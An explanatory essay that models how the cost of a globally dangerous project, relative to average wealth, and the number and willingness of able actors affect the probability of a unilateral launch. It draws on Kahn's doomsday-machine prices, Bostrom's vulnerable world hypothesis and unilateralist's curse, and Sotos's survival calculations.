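# How the cost of a dangerous project, relative to average wealth, affects the chance that someone launches it

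## Why one launcher is enough, and what "expensive" means

Some projects could harm everyone on Earth even if only one person, firm or state carried them out. Examples include releasing a self-spreading organism and cooling the whole planet with reflective particles. Cost is one obstacle. Nobody can carry out such a project while it costs vastly more than anyone can raise, but more actors become able to as its cost falls or people grow richer. This is the basis of an argument about unilateral launch, meaning launch by one actor or one small group without the consent of the others it affects. The argument is that people are safe from a dangerous project while its cost is very large relative to average wealth, but that somebody will probably launch it once that is no longer true. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made an early version of this argument in 1965, using a series of falling prices.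 No later paper seems to have become the standard reference, and parts of the argument are spread across writing on extraterrestrial civilisations, collective decisions and space travel.

Judging the argument takes numbers for its terms, starting with how many people have to agree before the thing happens.

### One actor, or nearly all

Suppose biologists learn to engineer an alga that draws carbon dioxide out of the air. If a ship releases it in the open sea, it starts a bloom that spreads through every ocean within a few years and wrecks most of the world's fisheries, and no method exists for removing it. Designing, growing and seeding the alga costs $10 billion in total. This imaginary alga is a convenient example because somebody might sincerely want to release it to remove carbon, while almost everyone else would pay a lot to stop them. Launching the project means releasing the alga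 once.

A release by one government is enough to put the alga in the water, even if every other government forbids it. The outcome therefore depends on the most willing person among those who can pay, however unusual that person may be. Measles vaccination, by contrast, protects a population only if most people take part, so the outcome depends on what the typical person does, and a single enthusiast or refuser makes little difference.

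Other undertakings need everyone to take part, so a single refusal stops them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) cites the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to free the dead god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him, and one giantess declines. The paper treats this as the same problem in reverse, since one party can block a project instead of launching it. If twenty states must all ratify a treaty, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the treaty has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of coming into force. By the same calculation, if each of twenty states independently has a 10% chance of releasing the alga, there is about an 88% chance that at least one does.

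Their closest historical match to the alga is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in the nineteenth century, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did, with a dozen or two animals from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful action becomes more likely as more well-meaning people judge it separately. Nobody could reverse the release of the alga, but they add that a milder form of the problem remains even when others can reverse an action, since doing so wastes resources and the two sides may keep undoing each other's work.

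### The chance that at least one actor launches

An able actor is a person, group or state that can pay for the project, and K is the expected number of them. Willingness, q, is the chance that an able actor launches. It covers everything other than money that affects whether they go ahead, including whether they want the outcome, can find biologists who will work for them, and can get the ship out of port before someone stops it.

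Start with a fixed number K of able actors who decide independently, each with the same q. One actor refrains with probability 1 − q. All K refrain with probability (1 − q)^K. The chance that at least one launches is whatever remains:

launch probability = 1 − (1 − q)^K

Bostrom and colleagues use the same expression, but their q is only the chance that one well-meaning agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one. The q defined above also covers agents who act out of greed or malice.

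When q is small, the natural logarithm ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so (1 − q)^K is close to exp(−qK), and the launch probability is about 1 − exp(−qK). To check the approximation, the physician John Sotos calculates in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) that ln(1 − 0.1) is −0.105 and ln(1 − 0.001) is −0.0010005. The exponential form also works when K is not a whole number. If the number of able actors follows a Poisson distribution with mean K, as counts of rare, independent things usually do, the formula is exact.

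If q = 0.001 and K = 1,000, each actor has a 99.9% chance of leaving the alga alone. The probability that all thousand do so is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.368, so the probability that at least one launches is about 63%.

In the approximate formula, the launch probability depends only on the product qK. When qK is well below 1, the probability is nearly equal to qK, so doubling the number of able actors roughly doubles it. At qK = 3, the probability is already 95%, and adding more actors hardly changes it. A fall in cost that multiplies K by ten can therefore raise the probability greatly or hardly at all, depending on the initial value of qK.

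Willingness must also be measured over a stated period. Sotos's model of how long technical civilisations survive uses E, the number of entities able to end their civilisation, and P, the chance per year that each one does so. For E = 1,000 and P = 0.001, he finds a median survival of about 0.7 years and a chance below one in a billion of lasting 25 years. If each actor instead decided only once, the same numbers would give a 63% chance of a launch and no risk after that. When q is a yearly probability, the chance of a launch over y years is about 1 − exp(−qKy). This assumes that K and q stay constant, which Sotos concedes is unlikely in a real civilisation.

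His E is close to K, but it counts only entities with what he calls the "full stack", meaning that they can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it in sufficient quantity. For nuclear weapons he puts E at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the designs are comparatively well known. An actor with plenty of money and no scientists counts toward K but not E. Either count works if q is estimated for the same set of actors. Multiplying a K based on fortunes by a q estimated for trained and equipped groups overstates the danger.

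Real actors differ in willingness. An appendix to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) handles this by multiplying the actors' separate chances of restraint together, so an actor with ten times the reference probability counts as roughly ten reference actors. The q in the short formula then becomes an average, but the same average can give different launch probabilities. If a thousand actors each have a q of 0.001, the chance of a launch is 63%. If 999 would never launch and one certainly will, the average is the same but the chance is 100%. Sotos assumes that any spread around the mean makes survival less likely than his uniform model implies. This is true when actors differ from one another, but not when the uncertainty is common to all of them. If there are even odds that all thousand have a q of zero or that all have a q of 0.002, the average is still 0.001, but the chance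 of a launch drops to about 43%.

### Zero, negligible and material chances

Once somebody can afford the project, the chance of a launch varies widely with K and q, as a few example values show. People often summarize the argument by saying only that this chance is "nonzero", which is too vague to be useful.

| Able actors (K) | Willingness (q), once for all | Launch probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, for certain | any value | exactly 0 |
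| 5 | one in a billion | about 5 in a billion |
| 5 | 0.001 | about 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | above 99.99% |

If nobody can pay for the project, the chance of a launch is exactly zero, whatever anyone wants. If the expected number of able actors, K, is 0.01, one might still exist, so cost alone doesn't rule out a launch. But because q cannot exceed 1, the launch probability cannot exceed K, so the chance is at most 1%.

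Once somebody can pay, affordability no longer limits the risk, which then depends on willingness. Five able actors with a q of one in a billion present a danger too small to be worth spending money to reduce. Sotos writes that civilisation is at risk whenever E and P are both above zero, because the median survival time is then finite. The algebra is correct, but this test does not separate serious risks from negligible ones. Two actors with a yearly P of 0.00035 give a median of about 1,000 years. Two actors with a yearly P of one in a trillion also give a finite median, but it is about 350 billion years, some 25 times the age of the universe.

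How large a chance must be to matter depends partly on the harm. Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the more destructive a single incident would be, the less easy it has to be to cause for the world to count as vulnerable. A 0.5% chance of losing most of the world's fisheries would justify a large effort at prevention, but the same chance of losing one bay's mussels is a nuisance. The size that matters also depends on the period, since a yearly chance of one in a million adds up to about 1% over ten thousand years.

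Bostrom also offers a thought experiment in which K changes enormously while human motives stay the same. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one. He asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Almost anyone could then build a bomb, including the people he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly, and he expects many cities would burn. Average willingness might well be lower across a whole population than among nine governments, but total willingness would be far higher. The thought experiment removes technical difficulty as well as expense, so it doesn't show how much of the present safety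 comes from price.

### Why cost is divided by wealth

Whether $10 billion is expensive depends on how rich the potential buyers are. Relative cost, r, is the cost of the project divided by average wealth per person. If average wealth is $100,000 (a round figure for illustration), the alga has an r of 100,000, so buying it would take everything that 100,000 average people own. If average wealth is $1,000, the same alga has an r of ten million. If r exceeds the number of people alive, the project costs more than everyone's wealth combined.

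The physicist Freeman Dyson used the same idea in *Interstellar Transport* (1968) to estimate a date for the first starships. One of his designs would cost about $100 billion, and he thought nobody in their right mind would build it while the gross national product of the United States was only a few times that sum. With growth of 4% a year, the economy would be a thousand times larger in about 200 years, and the ship would then feel like a $100 million purchase, roughly the cost of a Saturn V rocket when he was writing. Dyson divided the ship's cost by the output of the whole economy, which suits a government that can tax all of it. For private launchers, wealth per person is the better divisor. If the economy grows a thousandfold while the population grows tenfold, output per person rises only a hundredfold. If wealth per person keeps pace with output per person, r falls by a factor of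 a hundred, and the additional people enter the calculation through K.

Adjusting a cost for inflation gives a different result from comparing it with average wealth. In a later essay on how earlier colonists paid for their voyages, *Pilgrim Fathers, Mormon Pioneers, and Space Colonists* (1978), Dyson put the cost of the Mayflower expedition at £2,500 in 1620 money. That is about $170,000 in mid-1970s dollars if converted by the price of goods, but about $6 million if converted by the wages of building workers. He preferred wages because they measure the human effort the voyage demanded, and by that measure it stretched the limits of what private people could do without a government. Relative cost applies the same reasoning but uses wealth instead of wages.

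Even so, r alone does not determine K. K also depends on how unequally a civilisation distributes its wealth, which affects how many fortunes reach 100,000 times the average, and on what those fortunes consist of. Wealth is what someone owns at a given time minus what they owe, while income is what they receive over a year. The amount a person can put into a project differs from both, because they have living expenses and much of what they own may be hard to sell.

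Dyson's comparison of colonists shows that income alone doesn't determine what people can spend. He estimated that passage cost a family about 2.5 years of an average wage on the Mormon crossing to Utah in the 1840s, and 7.5 years on the Mayflower. He put the limit of self-financing somewhere between two and seven years' income, because he thought a dedicated person with some help from friends could save two or three years' income, but nobody with a family to feed could save seven. The Mormons paid their own way, while the Mayflower settlers borrowed from investors in London and took 28 years to clear their debts. A count of able actors therefore has to include people who can borrow or find backers, so K may include an alga enthusiast who has modest savings but very rich friends.

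The very rich, however, may be able to spend less than their wealth suggests. An industrialist worth $12 billion looks able to afford the $10 billion alga, but if the fortune is mostly shares in one company, selling them quickly would lower their price. Suppose such a person can turn only a quarter of their wealth into cash for the project. Raising $10 billion would then take a fortune of $40 billion, or 400,000 times the average in the example, so K would be smaller. Saleable assets matter much less for a state, since a government that collects $1 trillion a year could pay for the alga with 1% of one year's revenue.

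## The view that high cost keeps dangerous projects from being launched

Herman Kahn argued that cost is a barrier by imagining a "doomsday machine", a device whose only function would be to destroy human life, at different prices. In *On Escalation* (1965), he asked what would happen if the machine cost $10, then raised the price in steps to $100 billion. The historian Alex Wellerstein reprints the passage in *Doomsday on the Cheap* (2013). The passage also describes what happens as a dangerous project gets cheaper, if it is read from the highest price to the lowest.

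### Kahn's prices

If people could make the machine from about $10 worth of materials, Kahn thought the end of the world would be "almost inevitable". Only the timing would be uncertain, anywhere from minutes to years. The formula for yearly willingness illustrates that range. About three billion people were alive in 1965. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of setting off a machine, the average wait for the first launch would be about four months. At one in a million, it would be about three hours.

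Kahn hardly changed his estimate for a project costing a few thousand dollars, or even hundreds of thousands. He believed the world held enough determined men willing to try blackmail, and enough psychopaths with money, to make the situation hopeless. Even a large rise in price can make little difference. Suppose the three billion people each have a yearly willingness of one in a million, so that qK is 3,000. A price that excludes 99.9% of them still leaves qK at 3, which gives a 95% chance that somebody launches within the year.

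Kahn thought the situation would change greatly if the price were several million or tens of millions of dollars, because few people or organisations could raise that much. The world would no longer be hours from its end, but its prospects would still be "very dark". He thought raising the price by another factor of 10 to 100 would improve matters by an order of magnitude. He did not estimate the number of buyers and may have meant that figure loosely, but if taken literally, it means the danger falls no faster than the price rises.

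In 1960 Kahn conjectured that a well-supported project begun that year could produce a machine by 1970 at a cost in the top range, $10 billion to $100 billion. Only the largest nations had such resources. He judged it unlikely that any of them would build a machine before a crisis, and thought that none could improvise one during a crisis.

Kahn gave these prices in dollars and did not compare them with average wealth. The Federal Reserve's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Net Worth, Level* puts the wealth of American households and nonprofits at $2.81 trillion at the end of 1965. The U.S. population was then 194.3 million, according to the World Bank's *Population, Total for United States*, so wealth averaged about $14,400 per person. For 2026, the Federal Reserve figure is $195.9 trillion and the population in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Population* is 342.6 million,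 or about $572,000 per person. Consumer prices rose by a factor of 10.6 over the same period, according to the index on US Inflation Calculator.

The table restates Kahn's prices with these figures. In it, "a few" and "several" both mean three. The fourth range also starts from $30 million, since Kahn did not say exactly which price the further factor of 10 to 100 should multiply.

| Price in 1965 | Multiple of average US wealth, 1965 | Same price in 2026 dollars | Multiple of average US wealth, 2026 |
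|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.0007 | $106 | 0.0002 |
| $3,000 to $300,000 | 0.2 to 21 | $32,000 to $3.2 million | 0.06 to 5.6 |
| $3 million to $30 million | 210 to 2,100 | $32 million to $318 million | 56 to 560 |
| $300 million to $3 billion | 21,000 to 210,000 | $3.2 billion to $32 billion | 5,600 to 56,000 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 690,000 to 6.9 million | $106 billion to $1.06 trillion | 185,000 to 1.85 million |

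Kahn first becomes more optimistic when a project costs somewhere between 20 and 200 times average American wealth. The multiples would be higher if measured against average wealth worldwide, which is lower.

Average American wealth rose about 40-fold between 1965 and 2026, much faster than consumer prices, so every multiple in the table fell by a factor of about 3.7. A machine that cost $10 billion in 1965, and whose price kept up with inflation, would now take the wealth of 185,000 average Americans instead of 690,000. It would be as affordable as a $2.7 billion machine was in 1965, which puts it in the next lower price range, although nobody has found a cheaper way to build it. The $10 billion alga costs about 17,500 times average American wealth in 2026, equivalent to a device that cost about $250 million in 1965. That is between the prices at which Kahn found the outlook very dark and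 those at which he thought it ten times better.

### Why expensive projects are easier to control

Wellerstein argues that high cost also protects people because "cost and control go hand-in-hand": an expensive weapons programme needs infrastructure that other people can see. His example is Little Boy, the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. Gold weighing as much as the bomb would have cost $5 million to $6 million in 1945, while the bomb's fissile material cost well over $1 billion. That was more than 0.12% of everything American households and nonprofits owned, and the same share would be about $240 billion in 2026.

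Most of the money went into enormous plants for separating the fissile form of uranium from the common one. Even an efficient programme that buys its equipment off the shelf needs serious infrastructure, so Wellerstein describes the bomb as a weapon made by states and for states. He thinks a few multinational corporations could probably build one too, if governments let them. He asks readers to imagine instead that every university physics department could make a bomb, or that somebody could make one from scratch in an old trailer, which would leave inspectors with no factories to look for.

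In the terms used here, price lowers K, while visibility lowers q because other people can interfere before the launch. Wellerstein combines the two by calling a project cheap when it takes little money and effort and carries little risk of getting caught. If the risk of getting caught is part of the cost, then costly projects are easier to control partly by definition.

An expensive project can also be hard to detect. The alga might cost $10 billion because it took years of failed experiments in ordinary laboratories, which satellite photographs would not reveal. A bomb can also become cheap for somebody who steals the expensive part. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the weapons designer Ted Taylor on what it would take to build a crude bomb with a better than even chance of knocking down one of the World Trade Center towers. Taylor listed about a dozen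 kilograms of plutonium-oxide powder, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. Almost all of the difficulty is in getting the plutonium. Wellerstein recognises that such a theft is possible and describes it as hijacking somebody else's investment.

The high price of a bomb is also partly a result of policy. Replying to a reader, Wellerstein points out that the United States took atomic energy out of the free market after the war. Private companies therefore never competed to lower the cost of fissile material, as they have with reading and writing DNA, and he concludes that the bomb was the easy case.

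### Easy nukes

Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines a nuclear bomb that takes neither much money nor a factory to build, only glass, metal and a battery. It begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version, Szilard sees at once that anybody could build a bomb, and he tries to keep the idea secret. Other physicists have little reason to stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret further.

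In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb and convinces the American government to ban nuclear physics. Some of the dismissed students and professors would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery themselves. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

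From this he generalises to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

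The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Second, global governance is also limited, and states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

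Bostrom expects this residual to exist in any large population. Its members might act out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, to extort others, or just to see what would happen. They threaten civilisation only if some of them also have the means. On the cost view, a high price protects people because most of the residual can't afford the project.

To illustrate his point about destructiveness and ease, Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. One produces a single bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons, and he thinks most cities would probably survive in a world where this was possible. The other produces a germ that kills billions from a single release, and he thinks it would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. Kahn's prices are for a machine that kills everyone, so they set a stricter standard than a less destructive project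 would need.

### When only states can pay

If only states can afford a dangerous project, a launch is not necessarily very unlikely, since even a few states can pose a large risk unless all of them are very unwilling to launch it.

Kahn gave three reasons to doubt that a government would build a doomsday machine. The project would be too spectacular to go unnoticed. It would also take years, so a government that became desperate during a crisis could not finish it in time. Finally, he doubted that any government would want one because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine summarises his view, its owner would have no control and no option between surrender and the end of the world. Wellerstein sums up the argument by saying that the expense makes the odds "pretty much nil". Kahn was less certain, and wrote only that the belief was "perhaps a reasonably well-founded one".

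The Cold War arsenals are hard to reconcile with this view. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argues in an excerpt published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, that the United States and Russia each have "an actual Doomsday Machine". He concedes that it isn't the system Kahn had in mind, but he believes an all-out nuclear war would be a calamity for most life on Earth and has been waiting to happen for more than fifty years.

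The United States and the Soviet Union bought nuclear weapons to deter or defeat each other, not to end the world, and by 1986 they had about 70,000 warheads. Bostrom thinks that eliminating all or most of them could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, which is roughly ten times the top of Kahn's price range for a doomsday machine in 2026 dollars. High cost did not stop these two governments, which had a strong reason to pay, though it did limit how many governments built such arsenals.

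No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, as Kahn's reasoning about motives would suggest, but experts disagree about how much of this was luck. Bostrom cites President Kennedy's belief that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. He also cites an estimate, based on records of near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50% chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, hold that the danger was always very low, but they attribute this to how governments behaved once they had the weapons.

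That behaviour could change even if the price stayed the same. In a variation Bostrom calls "safe first strike", only large, advanced states can build nuclear weapons, but each can easily track the other's missile submarines and cannot detect a launch in time. Whoever strikes first destroys the other side and survives more or less intact. Each would then have reason to attack out of fear of the other, so q would rise sharply while K stayed at two.

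Another problem with this view is that the cost is for building the weapons, and using them is a separate decision. A state that has already built the industry can also add destructive power cheaply. Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but cites an estimate of $4.9 million in 1996 dollars for one B83, a later American bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons. That estimate includes the bomb's development but not its operation.

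More people may also be able to launch a weapon than there are governments able to pay for one, since the people who launch it don't have to buy it themselves. Bostrom reports Ellsberg's claim that, for a significant part of the Cold War, American leaders delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down the chain of command. Even more officers were physically able to launch them but had no authority to. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

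### Protection against a cheap device

If the machine costs $10, nobody can look for its factory or count on a long construction period. Kahn could think of only one defence, a "disciplined absolutist power elite" with a complete monopoly on the relevant knowledge, and he doubted that such a system would last. Wellerstein explains that when the materials are cheap, knowledge is the main thing left to control. He suggests that this is why computer viruses are everywhere and atomic bombs are not.

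Bostrom considers milder measures and finds that none of them works in general. Censorship gains time, but somebody else can rediscover the secret. Restricting materials helps with plutonium but not with something as common as glass. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

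Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people a future technology would require, and the number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving a population reduces it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere across four orders of magnitude, halving the population makes a difference in only about 7.5% of cases.

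Bostrom is left with much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. The policing might be what he calls a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that at $140 per person per year this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Governance between states matters because a pandemic could start in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens.

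Bostrom accepts much of the objection that such powers invite tyranny. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone replace it. Keeping the system switched off until an emergency would still leave the danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that only a warrant can activate. Officials might respect the rules for years, but the cameras would be hard to dismantle and would be available to whoever took power next.

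In reply, he suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Waiting until the danger is clear is also risky, because building the system would take years and a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning. He gives no overall judgement on whether the protection is worth the risk of oppression.

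The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger justifies this reasoning. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they focus on unlikely extremes. Bostrom could still be right, since one unexpected discovery could suddenly make mass destruction cheap. But the lack of such data weakens the case for accepting permanent surveillance now, when the loss of privacy would be certain and the likelihood of such a discovery is unknown.

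Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive basic research should continue forever, but he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions. He proposes a form of surveillance that people could prove is beneficial, and admits he struggles to reconcile those institutions with safer technology.

Some of Bostrom's narrower proposals would keep dangerous technology expensive instead of putting everyone under surveillance. He would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because cheaper or smaller enrichment plants would weaken one of the main barriers to making a nuclear bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He would also have a few closely monitored companies sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that individuals could not buy their own machines. These measures would burden the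 public much less than universal surveillance, but they only work against dangers that have already been recognised.

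## The view that the number of independent deciders matters most

On this view, the number of separate decisions about whether to launch a project matters more than its price, and a high price helps mainly by keeping that number down. People who want a disaster, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, are an obvious threat, but well-meaning actors can also misjudge a harmful project and launch it. Each extra decider is another chance for that mistake, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

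Sometimes the price of a weapon does not affect the number of independent deciders. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Building the bomb was still enormously expensive, but publishing the design required no uranium or factory. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

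### Honest mistakes

In their model, N actors each consider a project whose true value to everyone is V\*. All of them want to launch if V\* is positive and to refrain if it is negative, but nobody knows what it is. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error d, independent of everyone else's, and launches if the estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. When V\* is negative, an actor launches by mistake only if d is larger than −V\*, which has probability 1 − F(−V\*). Putting this in place of q in the earlier formula gives

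launch probability = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

Suppose five governments are each judging whether to release the alga. The true value of the release is −1, and the errors in their estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each government has about a 16% chance of thinking the release worthwhile, and the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 58%.

Nobody in this example is greedy, and the errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The average of the five estimates is probably close to the truth, and it would get closer with more governments. But the highest estimate determines whether the alga goes into the water, and it tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

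An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves in a footnote that the launch probability approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the project's net harm exceeds it. In that case, no actor ever makes a big enough mistake to launch. This exception may apply to sincere people considering a project that would obviously kill everyone, but not to people who want that result. The curse is therefore most dangerous for projects like the alga, which have a real benefit that somebody could overrate.

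### Adding a price to the model

Bostrom and colleagues leave out the cost of a launch to the actor who carries it out. Let c be that private cost, measured in the same units as V\*. An actor now launches only if the estimate is above c, which requires an error above c − V\*, so the launch probability becomes 1 − F(c − V\*)^N.

With a private cost of 1, a government has to overestimate the alga's value by more than 2 before it acts. The chance that a given government does so falls from 16% to 2.3%, and the chance that at least one of the five launches falls from 58% to about 11%. But with 100 actors facing the same cost, the chance that at least one launches rises to about 90%.

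Cost therefore excludes actors who cannot pay, which lowers N, and deters actors who could pay but aren't convinced enough to spend the money. Counting fortunes captures only the first effect. The second weakens as people grow richer, since $10 billion is a smaller sacrifice to someone with $400 billion than to someone with $40 billion. A fall in relative cost both adds deciders and makes each of them less selective.

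The next table shows how many actors are needed to bring the launch probability back to 58% at different private costs, with the true value still at −1.

| Private cost | Actors needed for a 58% chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | about 38 |
| 2 | about 640 |
| 3 | about 27,000 |

On these figures, a high cost looks like a strong defence, because offsetting each further unit of cost takes a larger multiple of actors. This result depends heavily on assuming that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If errors instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, extreme errors are more common, and about 500 actors are enough at a cost of 3. It is not obvious how to tell which distribution fits the errors that governments or billionaires make when judging something nobody has done before.

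The private cost does little to stop good projects. If the alga's true value were +1 and the private cost were 1, each of the five governments would have an even chance of acting, and the chance that at least one acted would be 97%. But the people willing to pay are those who believe most strongly in the project, whether or not they are right. When a project is harmful, they are the ones who have overestimated it most.

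### Counting people who could end civilisation

In Sotos's model, each of E deciders has a yearly chance P of ending civilisation, whether through hatred, greed, mental illness or ineptitude. Civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), so the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. In his model, only about one civilisation in 10^24 is left after 80 times the median survival time, and he estimates that the visible universe has about 10^24 stars.

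To estimate E for the Earth, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for articles published from 2008 to 2015 and indexed under "genetic techniques". After he removed letters, news and similar items, 585,004 articles remained, with about 1.56 million author names. Roughly 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles. His later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, supposes that each of these people has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, and gives a median survival time of 3.8 years. This matches the formula, which gives 0.693/(180,000 × 0.000001) = 3.85.

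The project may require $1 billion for staff and equipment as well as knowledge. The later paper counts 2,755 people and families with that much money in 2021. At the same yearly chance per decider, civilisation's median lifespan is about 251 years, which recalculation also confirms. The $1 billion price therefore makes civilisation's expected future 65 times as long, entirely by reducing the number of deciders. If their number then grew by 1% a year, the median would fall to about 126 years, according to the growth formula in Sotos's first paper.

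The results depend on the one-in-a-million figure, which is an assumption. If the true chance were one in a hundred million, 180,000 capable people would give a median of 385 years. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low. On his figures, civilisation had about a 41% chance of surviving the five years after the later paper appeared in August 2021. Its survival is weak evidence against those figures, and weaker still because only survivors could observe the outcome.

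The count of 180,000 probably overstates E as well. Sotos points out that some authors publish under several names, and that far fewer people engineer organisms. Scientists also work in groups, so they may not be able to act separately. If ten of them share each laboratory and none could make the plague alone, there are 18,000 deciders and the median is about 38 years. A defence such as a vaccine lowers E further, but only if people receive it in time, and each new organism may need a different one.

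Since only the product of number and willingness matters, one person can add more risk than the rest of the group combined. In an example from *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, one of the 2,755 rich people has a 15% chance per year of ending civilisation, which cuts the median time until civilisation ends from 251 years to 4.2. That person adds about as much risk as 160,000 ordinary members of the group. The number of deciders can still be the better thing to watch, because cheaper technology can multiply it a thousandfold within a few decades, and there is no reason to expect motives to change that quickly. But for any given group, it may be more useful to know who is in it than how large it is.

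### Careful actors need not be cursed

Actors who understand the problem can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor who is working for the common good and could launch or block a project alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias.

Actors can follow the principle through reasoning alone. An actor's decision to launch makes a difference only if nobody else launches, so each government should ask what it would think of the alga if every other government had looked at the evidence and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for launching when true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should launch only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four.

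A private cost of 1 has exactly the same effect on otherwise naive actors as a threshold of 1. For four well-meaning governments, that cost happens to make them as cautious as they should have been anyway. When the cost falls and more actors can afford the project, each should require a higher estimate before acting, but the lower cost leads them to accept a lower one.

Even perfectly careful actors sometimes launch bad projects. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each actor sees a red or a green light, and green is right 75% of the time. Suppose red is equally reliable, the project is as likely to be good as bad, and a good launch gains as much as a bad one loses. If five actors launch whenever they see green, a bad project goes ahead 76% of the time. They do best by launching on only about 43% of green lights, chosen at random. This cuts the chance of launching a bad project to 43%, while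 a good one still goes ahead 86% of the time. As the group grows, each member should act on fewer green lights, and the chance of launching a bad project then settles at about 42% instead of climbing toward 100%. If actors reason this carefully, the number of deciders matters little, but a large risk remains that only sharing information could reduce.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider rules for deciding together, because they doubt that people can do such calculations in practice and because actors may not know how many others could launch. The table compares several of these rules, along with the private cost, for a project with a true value of −1.

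| How the actors decide | Launch probability, 5 actors | Launch probability, 100 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 58% | almost 100% |
| The same, with a private cost of 1 | 11% | 90% |
| The tallest actor decides for everyone | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | below one in a billion |
| Everyone acts on the average estimate | 1% | below one in a billion |

Letting the tallest actor decide is a deliberately arbitrary way to pick one decider regardless of opinion, but it still works better than a private cost of 1 when the group is large. Voting and pooling do much better because the errors partly cancel out, and under these two rules adding actors makes everyone safer.

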